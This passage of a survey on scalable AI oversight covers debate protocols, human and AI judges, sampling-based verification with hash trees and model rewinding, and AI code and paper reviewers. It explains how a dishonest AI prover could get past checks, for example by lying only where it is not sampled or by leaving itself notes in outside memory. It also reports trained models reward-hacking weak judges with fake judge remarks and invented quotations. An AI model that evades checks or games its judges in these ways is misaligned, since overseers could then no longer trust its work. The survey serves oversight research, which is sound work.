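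The opponent has to pick a false claim in every round, so its chance of catching the prover falls quickly in longer debates. With ρ at 4 and two rounds of splitting, the chance is at least 1/16, and 47 debates are enough to catch a false claim with 95% probability. With five rounds, the chance may be as low as 1/1,024, and reaching 95% could take about 3,070 debates, or 51 hours if a person spent one minute on the final claim in each. Checking every small claim would take far longer, because five rounds with 99 papers each would produce over nine billion of them.

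Li and colleagues show that honesty is the best strategy on each question, whatever the other side does. This new guarantee is stronger in one respect than that of prover-estimator debate, which rewards honesty only on average over many questions and only against an estimator adapted to the prover.

They also proved that no protocol can do much better under the same assumptions. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, reliably checking the argument takes on the order of ρ^d oracle queries. Each query is a question put to a human judge or to a debater's accurate prediction of that judge, and the result assumes that nothing else is known about how the judge decides. Debaters can answer many of these queries in place of people, but checking a long, sensitive argument still takes many queries in total. A method that needs fewer would have to use more knowledge of how people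 judge.

### Early experiments

The theory treats a human judgement as correct by definition, so it doesn't cover judges who make mistakes. Experiments have to show how well real judges do.

The 2018 paper included a small test without people, in which two programs argued about which handwritten digit an image showed. Each could reveal a few pixels to the judge, a weak image classifier. With six randomly chosen pixels, the classifier identified 59.4% of digits correctly. When the debaters chose the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier chose among ten digits in the first case and only two in the second. On the other hand, the liar counted as winning if any of the nine possible lies worked. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, so the test left out much of what makes human debates difficult.

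Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people debate questions about QuALITY passages, and one or two rounds of debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported better results with debaters who could read a passage hidden from the judge. Debate between skilled humans outperformed consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Debate did not outperform consultancy when GPT-4 took the place of the human debaters.

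In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between language models improved weaker judges' accuracy when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judges, and that more persuasive debaters improved it further. Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. The difference matters for oversight because a debater can easily demonstrate an error by quoting a hidden passage, but a more capable system often has no such passage to quote.

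In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate helped only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also cite Engels and colleagues (2025), who compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability. In all four games, success fell as the system under oversight became stronger.

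### People as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with human judges. The 507 participants judged claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a wrong belief about the topic. Most participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. One group received advice from a single AI instead of reading a debate, and another read a debate and then answered a question on a related point. Each debater had three turns, with a target of under 100 words per turn, so a debate took only a few minutes to read.

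| What people judged | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| A debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| A single adviser, right or wrong | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| A debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| A debate, by majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| A debate, by vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The improvements in the first row and in the two rows on voting are statistically significant. The improvement on related points is not, so it is weak evidence that people apply what they learn from a debate to other questions.

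Even the significant result for single judges is modest. Based on the percentages, about 92 people judged a debate alone and 80 heard a single adviser. With groups that small, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance, or than the single-adviser group's 48.8%. The debate group also happened to start well below 50%, which left more room to improve.

Judges' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. Among judges who had read a debate, those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 27.6% of the judges. An overseer could accept those verdicts and spend more time on the rest. Discussing the debate with other judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

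*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetorical tricks can change a verdict. Two AI debaters accused different suspects in a detective story that the judge hadn't read. In most debates, one side used a trick, such as technical jargon, padding, a logical fallacy or repeated emphasis on an early point. Both sides had to keep to the facts of the story.

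The 369 judges each read one debate, in a session planned to take 15 minutes, and earned a bonus if they named the real culprit. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The researchers had kept only debates in which a trick swayed at least one of six AI judges and turned none against the side using it, so ordinary uses of the same tricks might have less effect. But systems trained to win debates would also keep whatever worked on their judges.

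Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Averaged over both orders, they did little better than chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order, but the study used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order. The truthful side may have had the easier case in the two stories where it spoke first.

Judges who explained their verdicts by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Directing judges to the evidence may therefore help, though the stronger judges may have looked for it anyway. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that the AI systems cooperate instead of competing, reducing their disagreement to simple points that a weak judge can verify. This leaves less room for persuasion.

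### AI models as judges

If every debate needs a human judge, human time still limits how many debates developers can run. Weaker AI models could judge instead, but their results are mixed. In Carro and colleagues' study, reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, which could be due to chance, and from 72.3% to 47.5% for the small model Gemma-3-4B. The two larger models already answered most questions correctly without the debates, so they had less room to improve than the human judges.

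These tests measured single debates between models not trained to debate. The 2018 proposal was about training, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answers. In the comparison condition, it judged solutions alone. In the debate condition, the trained model also played a critic that attacked each solution and was rewarded when the judge rejected the solution.

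| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| The right answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the weak judge and the right answers. More importantly, without a critic, accuracy fell later in training while the rewards kept rising, because the model had learned to exploit the judge. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions included remarks written as if they came from the judge or a critic. The judge's own assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak. This is an advantage where nobody has the right answers, because developers then can't tell when to stop training.

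The critic also exploited the judge. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which left less room to explain a subtle mistake. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect because it was rewarded only for rejections. When the researchers made the judge weaker, the critic invented quotations from solutions and the judge often accepted them. Letting the first system reply to the critic made the weaker judge more reliable. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, solutions improved but the critic increasingly won with spurious objections.

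Kenton and colleagues then tested separately whether a critic could find errors and whether it could demonstrate them. They trained it with two kinds of reward, both based on the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but it made only slow progress when rewarded for convincing the weaker judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for the critic to learn from it. In that experiment, much of the difficulty of refuting a wrong solution lay in getting the judge to agree.

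## Checking a random sample of the work

Debate relies on an honest system that can find its opponent's mistakes. Some tasks don't need such a system, because a wrong conclusion would require so many wrong steps that a person who checks a few at random would almost certainly find one. Longer work doesn't take the person more time to check. But many of the tasks that most need oversight aren't like this, because one wrong step can change the result.

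### How many checks are enough

Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 customer complaints, records whether each one is about late delivery, and reports that most of them are. Suppose also that this conclusion can be wrong only if at least a tenth of the 10,000 answers are wrong. A person who checks one answer at random then has at least a 10% chance of finding a wrong one. If e is the smallest fraction of wrong answers that can produce a wrong conclusion, the chance that k random checks all miss is at most

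(1 − e)^k

With e = 0.1, 44 checks bring this to about 1%. At five minutes each, they take under four hours, while checking all 10,000 answers would take more than 800. If there were a million complaints, 44 checks would still be enough.

The number of checks needed rises as e falls. A 99% chance of finding a wrong answer takes 13 checks if e is 30%, 44 if it is 10% and 459 if it is 1%. If a single wrong answer among the 10,000 can change the conclusion, a person would have to check 9,900 answers for a 99% chance of finding it. Checking 44 would give less than a 0.5% chance.

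### Why the answers must come first

Sampling works only if the AI system has committed to all its answers before it learns which ones the person will check. Otherwise it can answer those truthfully and lie about the rest. The person also has to confirm that the reported conclusion follows from the committed answers, or the system could record 10,000 true answers and then report a conclusion that doesn't follow from them.

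A system that has written 10,000 short answers can send the whole list, and an ordinary program can count them. For longer work, a hash tree lets the system commit to its answers without sending them all. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and nobody can feasibly find two texts that give the same string. The system hashes each answer, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single string, the root, remains. It sends the root to the verifier, the person or program that checks its work. To reveal one answer later, it sends that answer and the neighbouring hashes on the path to the root, which is 20 hashes for a million answers. The verifier recalculates the root from these, and the result won't match the original root if the system has changed the answer.

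The sample also has to be unpredictable. In *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) considered the claim that most answers in a long list are "yes". If the checking procedure is public and makes no random choices, a dishonest system can work out which few answers will be checked, make those correct and falsify the others. They proved that no such procedure can check robust tasks in general with few questions, unless it starts from a long set of public parameters. Their method gives the verifier a secret key that hides which answers will be checked. The system can then produce a proof without back-and-forth and extend it as the work continues, but only someone with the key can check it.

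### One decisive answer

Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s how an untrusted party can prove the result of a long calculation to a verifier that does far less work. The method rewrites the calculation as equations between polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3x. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so comparing them at almost any random point exposes even a single mistake in the calculation.

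Human judgements don't fit into this method. A lawyer can say whether clause 12 or clause 13 of a contract is acceptable, but the polynomials would also need values at points in between, and there is no clause 12.5 to judge. The theory therefore treats the lawyer as an oracle, a source that the verifier can question but not inspect.

Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no method can check every computation that relies on an oracle while asking the oracle only a few questions. Goldwasser and Kalai explain that a dishonest prover (the system making the claim) can give one false oracle answer and do everything else correctly, so the verifier can notice the lie only by asking the oracle that particular question. The result holds even if the prover and verifier exchange many messages and the prover has limited computing power. Debate avoids the problem by assuming that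 one debater is honest.

### A protocol with a single prover

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, showed in July 2026 that a single untrusted prover is enough if the computation is robust. This means that its result stays the same if a small fraction of its intermediate answers are wrong. Their most efficient protocol for such tasks works as follows:

1. The prover does the whole task and records every question that calls for human judgement, along with the answer.
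2. It builds a hash tree from this list and sends the root to the verifier.
3. It proves, using a standard cryptographic method, that it knows a list that matches the root and leads to the claimed result. The proof is short, and the verifier never reads the list.
4. The verifier picks 2/e positions at random, and the prover reveals the question and answer at each.
5. A person answers the same questions, and the verifier accepts the result if all the answers match.

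With e = 0.1, a person answers 20 questions, whether the task involved a thousand or a million. If a tenth of the prover's answers are wrong, there is about a 12% chance that none of the 20 checks will find an error. With 44 checks, the chance falls to about 1%.

The protocol's cryptography protects only against provers with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that works against provers with unlimited computing power, but it needs more human answers if some questions depend on the answers to earlier ones. With ten layers of such questions, it needs roughly ten times as many. The verifier's computing time also grows with the size of the task.

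If the oracle is a database instead of a person, one question can be enough even for a task that isn't robust, because a database's contents, unlike a lawyer's opinions, can be extended to a polynomial with values between the records. Someone the verifier trusts would have to provide those values, since the prover could lie about them.

The theory lets the prover consult the oracle as often as it likes, but in practice the AI system would have to predict most of the human answers, because otherwise people would still have to answer every question. If it predicted 2% of them wrongly, its conclusion would still be correct with e = 0.1, but all 44 checks would match only 41% of the time, so the verifier would usually reject it.

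The verifier can reduce these false alarms by making more checks and allowing a few mismatches. If it makes 200 checks and allows up to nine mismatches, it has less than a 1% chance of rejecting a system with 2% wrong answers and less than a 1% chance of accepting one with 10% wrong answers.

People's inconsistency is harder to allow for. The theory assumes that the oracle always gives the same answer to a question, but the experts in Patwardhan and colleagues' study agreed on only 71% of comparisons. When experts disagree this often, a mismatch between one person and the AI system is weak evidence that the system is wrong.

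### Restoring a model to a saved state

*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, October 2026) replaced the hash tree with rewinding, which the verifier can do when it controls the computer running the AI model. After the model finishes the work, the verifier saves the model's state and asks it about one answer. The verifier restores the saved state before asking about the next answer, so the model has no memory of the previous question.

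A model restored to the same saved state before each question can't adjust its answers to fit earlier ones, as a witness under cross-examination can. Its answers to all possible questions are therefore fixed in advance, as if they had been written down in a list. The saved state must include any random numbers the model will use, or its answers could change from one restoration to the next.

The verifier still has to confirm that the human answers lead to the result. The model encodes its record of the work with an error-correcting code, so changing one step changes a large share of the encoded record. The verifier can then check the ordinary steps by reading a few places in that record, and has to check only a sample of the human answers.

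For a robust task, Guan and colleagues prove the following:

- An honest model that does the work correctly always passes.
- A dishonest model passes with a probability of at most one-third, whatever its computing power. Five separate runs reduce this to about 0.4%.
- Each run takes about 1.8/e human answers, or 18 if e is 0.1.
- The model's computing time grows in proportion to that of the original task.
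- The verifier's computing time depends mainly on the length of the input and output and on e. Before the first use, though, it has to process a full description of the computation, which it can reuse for other inputs.

The method uses no cryptography, so its guarantee doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about which problems are hard. The model also doesn't have to compute hashes. When Guan and colleagues adapted an existing proof system for ordinary calculations to use rewinding, it produced proofs about twice as fast.

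The guarantee fails if the model has any outside memory that the verifier doesn't restore. A model that can write to a file or send a message to another system could leave itself a note about earlier questions. The verifier would have to cut off these channels or restore them too, which is harder for an agent that works with web access and other tools.

### A test with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tried the protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. Their oracle was a weak image classifier like the one in the 2018 debate experiment, which sees only six pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image, each time to judge whether they came from, say, a 5, and took the majority verdict. The researchers could calculate e exactly by counting how many answers would have to change to reverse the majority, and the median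 e was between 0.30 and 0.32. They set the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion.

| Questions in the full computation | Questions the verifier asked (median) | Verifier's time compared with doing the full computation |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | About 7,000 times as long |
| 1 million | 76 | 4 times as long |
| 17 million | 78 | 0.39 times as long |
| 67 million | 80 | 0.12 times as long |

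The verifier saved running time only when there were more than about seven million questions. At the largest sizes, the prover took about 60 times as long as the plain computation (0.9 seconds instead of 0.016).

The protocol would look better in these timings if the oracle were slower. The classifier's answers had been calculated in advance, and looking one up took less than a billionth of a second. If a person needed a minute per question, the 76 checks for the smallest computation would take an hour and a quarter, while answering all 256 questions would take more than four hours. At the largest size, 80 minutes of checking would replace about 128 years of continuous work.

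The test provides little evidence about whether real tasks are robust, because the researchers used only images for which e was at least one-eighth in the smallest computation. It also did not count the time needed to restore the prover before every question, which for a large AI model means copying its state. Guan and colleagues point out that, for a simple majority, the verifier could have estimated the result without a prover by asking the classifier about a similar number of random pixel sets. The protocol is necessary only when the computation does more than count the answers, or uses them to choose later questions.

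### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues borrow the example of a long legal contract from the work on doubly-efficient debate. But a contract can have 499 sound clauses and one that ruins the client. The AI system can present that contract as acceptable by giving just one wrong answer in 500, so the task isn't robust. A person would need to check 495 clauses for a 99% chance of finding the bad one. The same problem arises with a program that has one security hole or a proof that depends on every step.

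Random checks work better for surveys of many records, provided the result isn't close. Suppose the system lists 70% of the 10,000 complaints as being about late delivery. If the true share is no more than half, at least 2,000 of its answers are wrong, so e is 0.2 and 21 checks are enough. If it lists 51%, as few as 100 wrong answers could have changed the result, and the verifier needs up to 459 checks. Here the verifier can work out e from the system's own list.

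Guan and colleagues give another example, in which an AI system reads hundreds of pages of records to decide which laws a company has broken. Sampling could work for checking whether the company routinely pays its suppliers late, because that depends on many records. But the evidence of a bribe may be a single transfer, which the sample would probably miss.

More complicated tasks make e difficult to establish. Suppose an investigator first asks whether a fault lies in the hardware or the software, and every later question depends on the answer. A wrong answer to that first question can misdirect the whole investigation, even if all the later answers are right. The researchers could calculate e for their majority votes, but nobody has a general way to calculate it for an open-ended report. If the verifier assumes that e is 0.1 when it is really 0.001, 44 checks have only about a 4% chance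 of catching a result that depends on the minimum number of lies.

### Does asking more people help?

Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could become robust through redundancy, for example by rephrasing each question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with human inconsistency. If each person is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of five is right 99% of the time. This takes five times as many judgements, so 44 checks require 220. Redundancy doesn't help with mistakes that people share, such as the misplaced DNA copying that all 12 experts accepted in Dong and colleagues' study.

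Repeating the questions doesn't make the contract robust against a dishonest system, because the system can choose where to lie. Five answers for each of 500 clauses make 2,500 answers, and three false ones are enough to hide the bad clause. That is 0.12% of the answers, compared with 0.2% when there was one answer per clause. The verifier would have to check nearly 2,000 individual answers to have a 99% chance of finding a false one.

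Overlapping questions would work better. The system could say whether a random half of the contract contains anything unacceptable, and a person could check the answer by reading that half. About half of these questions would cover the bad clause, so the system would have to lie in about half of its answers, and seven checks would catch it 99% of the time. But each check means reading 250 clauses, so seven checks mean reading 1,750, three and a half times as many as in the whole contract. Smaller groups of clauses don't reduce the total much, because each check then has a lower chance of covering the bad clause.

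### Signed answers

Digital signatures can make up for a lack of robustness. Goldwasser and Kalai and, independently, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, studied oracles that sign each answer together with its question, using a signature nobody else can forge. The prover gives a short proof that all the answers it used carry valid signatures and lead to the claimed result. The verifier doesn't need to ask any questions, even if a single answer decides the outcome.

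A doctor could sign medical judgements, a laboratory could sign its measurements, and secure hardware could sign answers from a database. The verifier has to trust these signers to keep their keys safe and sign only genuine answers. Chiesa and colleagues were mainly interested in confidentiality, which spot checks can breach. For example, a company that asks a laboratory whether a secret molecule binds to its target has to reveal the molecule's structure, and a verifier who repeats the question also learns the structure.

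Signatures don't save the signer any work, however. A lawyer would have to judge and sign every clause of a 500-clause contract, whereas sampling saves time because the AI system predicts most of the lawyer's answers. Signatures are more useful when the answers come from a database or an instrument, or when many people need to check the same result without asking the lawyer again. A signature also proves only that the lawyer gave an answer, so it would still be valid if the lawyer misread the fatal clause and wrongly approved it.

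## AI reviewers that look for errors

A lawyer who checks a random sample of clauses would probably miss the one bad clause in a 500-clause contract. An AI reviewer can read all 500 and list the ones that look wrong, so the lawyer has to judge only those. Researchers call this kind of model a critic. It lists alleged errors in an output, such as a program or a report, and a person decides which are real. Unlike in a debate, no second model defends the output. Critics save human time if confirming an error takes much less work than finding it, and if they don't report too many errors that aren't real.

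### The first critics

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained a language model on human-written critiques of short summaries. Reviewers then looked for flaws in new summaries. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The assisted reviewers found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer.

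Some of the extra flaws might have been bad suggestions that reviewers accepted by mistake. To find out, the researchers used summaries in which the writers had deliberately included a subtle flaw. Reviewers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra critiques were about as sound as the rest.

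The models also seemed to detect flaws that they didn't describe, so a reviewer who relies on the list won't learn about them. The models were better at judging whether a summary had a flaw than at pointing one out, and Saunders and colleagues found no clear sign that this gap narrowed in larger models.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the same program, and could easily tell which ones had caught the bug because they had inserted it themselves. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings, and trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

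When CriticGPT reviewed a program, a search procedure produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised

A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints.

In OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each program. It also reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who started from its list and deleted what they disagreed with caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones, though still more than people working without it. The paper acknowledges that trainers sometimes mislabelled an answer after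 reading about a nonexistent problem.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, a second rater reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The 24% covers only answers that the critic had flagged, so the comparison makes the critic look somewhat better than it is. About three in four flags did not lead to a substantially lower rating.

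McAleese and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on the AI-assisted ratings writes better code. They warned that AI critics could add their own consistent biases to the ratings.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

By December 2025, an AI reviewer was checking every pull request inside OpenAI and more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). CriticGPT had reviewed short pieces of code in isolation, but the newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. Both abilities helped it catch more serious bugs and raise fewer false alarms.

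The developers deliberately let it miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. In their formula, a comment is worth showing if this value is positive:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that catching a bug saves an engineer 60 minutes, judging a comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 5 because the engineer makes an unnecessary change. The AI reviewer should show any comment with more than a 23% chance of being right. If catching the bug saves 600 minutes, a 2.5% chance is enough. A reviewer tuned for everyday bugs may therefore withhold a comment that would be worth checking in a safety-critical system.

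Engineers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of the AI reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

Judging a comment can be slow. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described several occasions when a comment on Trębacz's own code looked wrong but proved right after an hour of investigation. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to evaluate the comments also found them hard to assess, because they hadn't written the code and didn't maintain it.

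### The human cost of each real error

If a share p of a reviewer's flags is real, a person has to judge 1/p flags on average to get one real error. If each flag takes t minutes to judge, every real error costs

t / p

minutes of human time. With t at 10 minutes and half of the flags real, that is 20 minutes, and with one flag in ten real it is 100.

Studies of open-source projects give a rough idea of p. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) examined 31,073 comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit that developers had responded to. Developers accepted 36.4% and rejected 56.3%, often because the comments were wrong, redundant or outside the scope of the change. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI agents and 56.5% of those from people.

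| Flags | Share that developers acted on or accepted | Human time per useful flag, at 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reviewer, inside the company | 52.7% | 19 minutes |
| CodeRabbit | 36.4% | 27 minutes |
| AI agents' code suggestions | 16.6% | 60 minutes |
| Human reviewers' code suggestions | 56.5% | 18 minutes |

The ten-minute figure is an assumption, and acceptance is only a rough guide to whether a comment is correct. Developers may reject a correct comment because the problem isn't worth fixing, or accept a wrong one to get the change approved.

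False alarms may also take longer to judge than real errors. A single failing test can confirm a bug, but to dismiss a false alarm the engineer may have to trace every route through the code. If real errors take 5 minutes to confirm and false alarms take 20 to dismiss, the cost per real error is

5 + 20 × (1 − p) / p

With CodeRabbit's 36.4%, that comes to 40 minutes. Clearer comments can reduce this time. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026), which covers 54,713 review comments by AI agents, notes that developers are more likely to change their code after concise comments that include code snippets.

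Even at 40 minutes per error, a critic can save the reviewer time. In the earlier example, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes on every draft, 10% of the drafts are wrong, and the reviewer catches 92% of those, which works out at 135 minutes per error found. Most of that time goes on correct drafts, and a critic lets the reviewer skip many of them.

The advantage depends on how often the outputs are wrong. Suppose a critic flags 70% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, and each flag takes ten minutes to check. If 20% of the outputs are faulty, 64% of the flags are real, and finding each real error takes about 16 minutes. If only 1% are faulty, 7% of the flags are real, and finding each real error takes about two and a half hours. The critic is no worse in the second case, but nearly all the outputs it reads are sound, and these produce most of its flags.

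### AI reviews of 22,977 papers

Reviewing a scientific paper takes longer than reviewing most code changes, and conferences are short of reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that reviewed all 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 a paper. The system examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and importance in separate stages, with tools for running code and searching the web. It then criticised and revised its own draft. The AI reviews were labelled as such, gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers.

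In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than human reviews for identifying technical errors, but were rated worse for dwelling on minor issues (by 0.38 points) and for containing technical errors (by 0.22). Almost half of the reviewers and committee members who rated an AI review agreed that it raised a concern a person would have struggled to catch, and almost half agreed that it missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper. Participation was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews were by AI, so the survey measures opinions more than accuracy.

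Biswas and colleagues planted 783 errors in published papers, one at a time. Their system caught 64%, compared with 43% for the same kind of model given a single prompt. Language models wrote the errors and judged whether the reviews caught them. For errors about a paper's importance, the stage that looked for them caught 53%, but the final review mentioned only 45%, so the system left out some errors it had already found.

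The reviews cost less than $23,000 in total. One person would need more than 3,800 hours to spend just ten minutes considering each one. Some respondents complained that the length of the reviews created extra work.

### One hundred planted errors

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) compares general models with two commercial reviewing tools, Refine.ink and Reviewer3. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting something important. The models found nearly all of the errors in the first set, which were too easy, so Litvak made the final set subtle.

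The table shows five of the eleven configurations tested. The last column is a calculation that assumes a person spends five minutes on every comment.

| Reviewer | Planted errors caught | Comments made | Price per paper | Human time per planted error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 | 36 minutes |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 | $0.30 | 53 minutes |
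| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | About $50 | 27 minutes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 200 | $0.004 | 28 minutes |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | Subscription | 21 minutes |

The best reviewer cost $3 for all ten papers, but judging its 512 comments would take 43 hours. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the other 441 comments could be made-up errors, trivial complaints or real errors in the original papers. If many are real errors, people would spend less time per real error found.

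Together, the systems caught 93 of the errors, 22 more than the best one alone. The eleven configurations made 3,641 comments in total. Many of these must be duplicates, which software could merge, but somebody would still have to judge the remaining comments.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about reporting every measure the researchers took. Without these statements, readers can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked. No system pointed out that they were missing. To notice an omission, a reviewer has to know what the paper should contain, because no sentence in it is wrong.

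Planted errors may differ from the errors that researchers make themselves. The test also included no models newer than June 2026. Litvak used a language model to match comments to planted errors, and only spot-checked the matches. Litvak wrote that "verification continues to be the bottleneck," and this was also true of checking the test.

### When two reviewers miss the same error

Pooling helps only if the reviewers miss different errors. Suppose two checkers each judge a false claim, and they wrongly accept it with probabilities a and b. The probability that both accept it is

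ab + ρ × √(a(1 − a)) × √(b(1 − b))

The correlation between two reviewers' mistakes, ρ, is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated. If each reviewer accepts 20% of false claims, 4% of false claims get past both when ρ is 0, and 9.8% do when ρ is 0.36.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) measured how correlated errors were between pairs of 15 open-weight models. It tested the models' written answers and also probes, which are simple classifiers that judge a claim from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another type of probe, errors were again less correlated in different-family pairs, but both models accepted slightly more false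 claims (8.9%, against 8.4% in same-family pairs).

The formula shows why the difference is so small. If two checkers each have a 20% error rate, lowering the correlation between their errors (ρ) from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces shared misses from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% and leaving ρ at 0.36 reduces shared misses to 6.8%. An overseer choosing a second checker should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to its model family.

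A checker can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The researchers gave each model pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one. This exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers, after an adjustment for their tendency to answer yes. In the rest, at least one model had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, which looks just like a correct verdict.

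Evidence is mixed on whether stronger models share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that AI judges of different kinds and from different companies tended to make the same mistakes, but *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16.1% on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks.

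A low overlap doesn't necessarily mean that two models' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose the overlap is the number of errors both models made, divided by the number that at least one of them made. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected overlap is about 5%, so 16% would be about three times the overlap expected by chance. If each is wrong 30% of the time, the overlap expected by chance is about 18%.

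*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested pairs of reviewers on 30 pieces of code and documentation written by Claude Opus 4.6, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude caught 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from Claude. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better than Claude's own.

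A second model can also help people decide what to check first. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how low a probability a second model assigned to each word of the first model's answer. On MMLU questions, this measure ranked a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one 73% of the time, compared with 59% for the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. The second model reads the answer once and doesn't write anything. The experiment used small, older models.

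### A proof search with three AI verifiers

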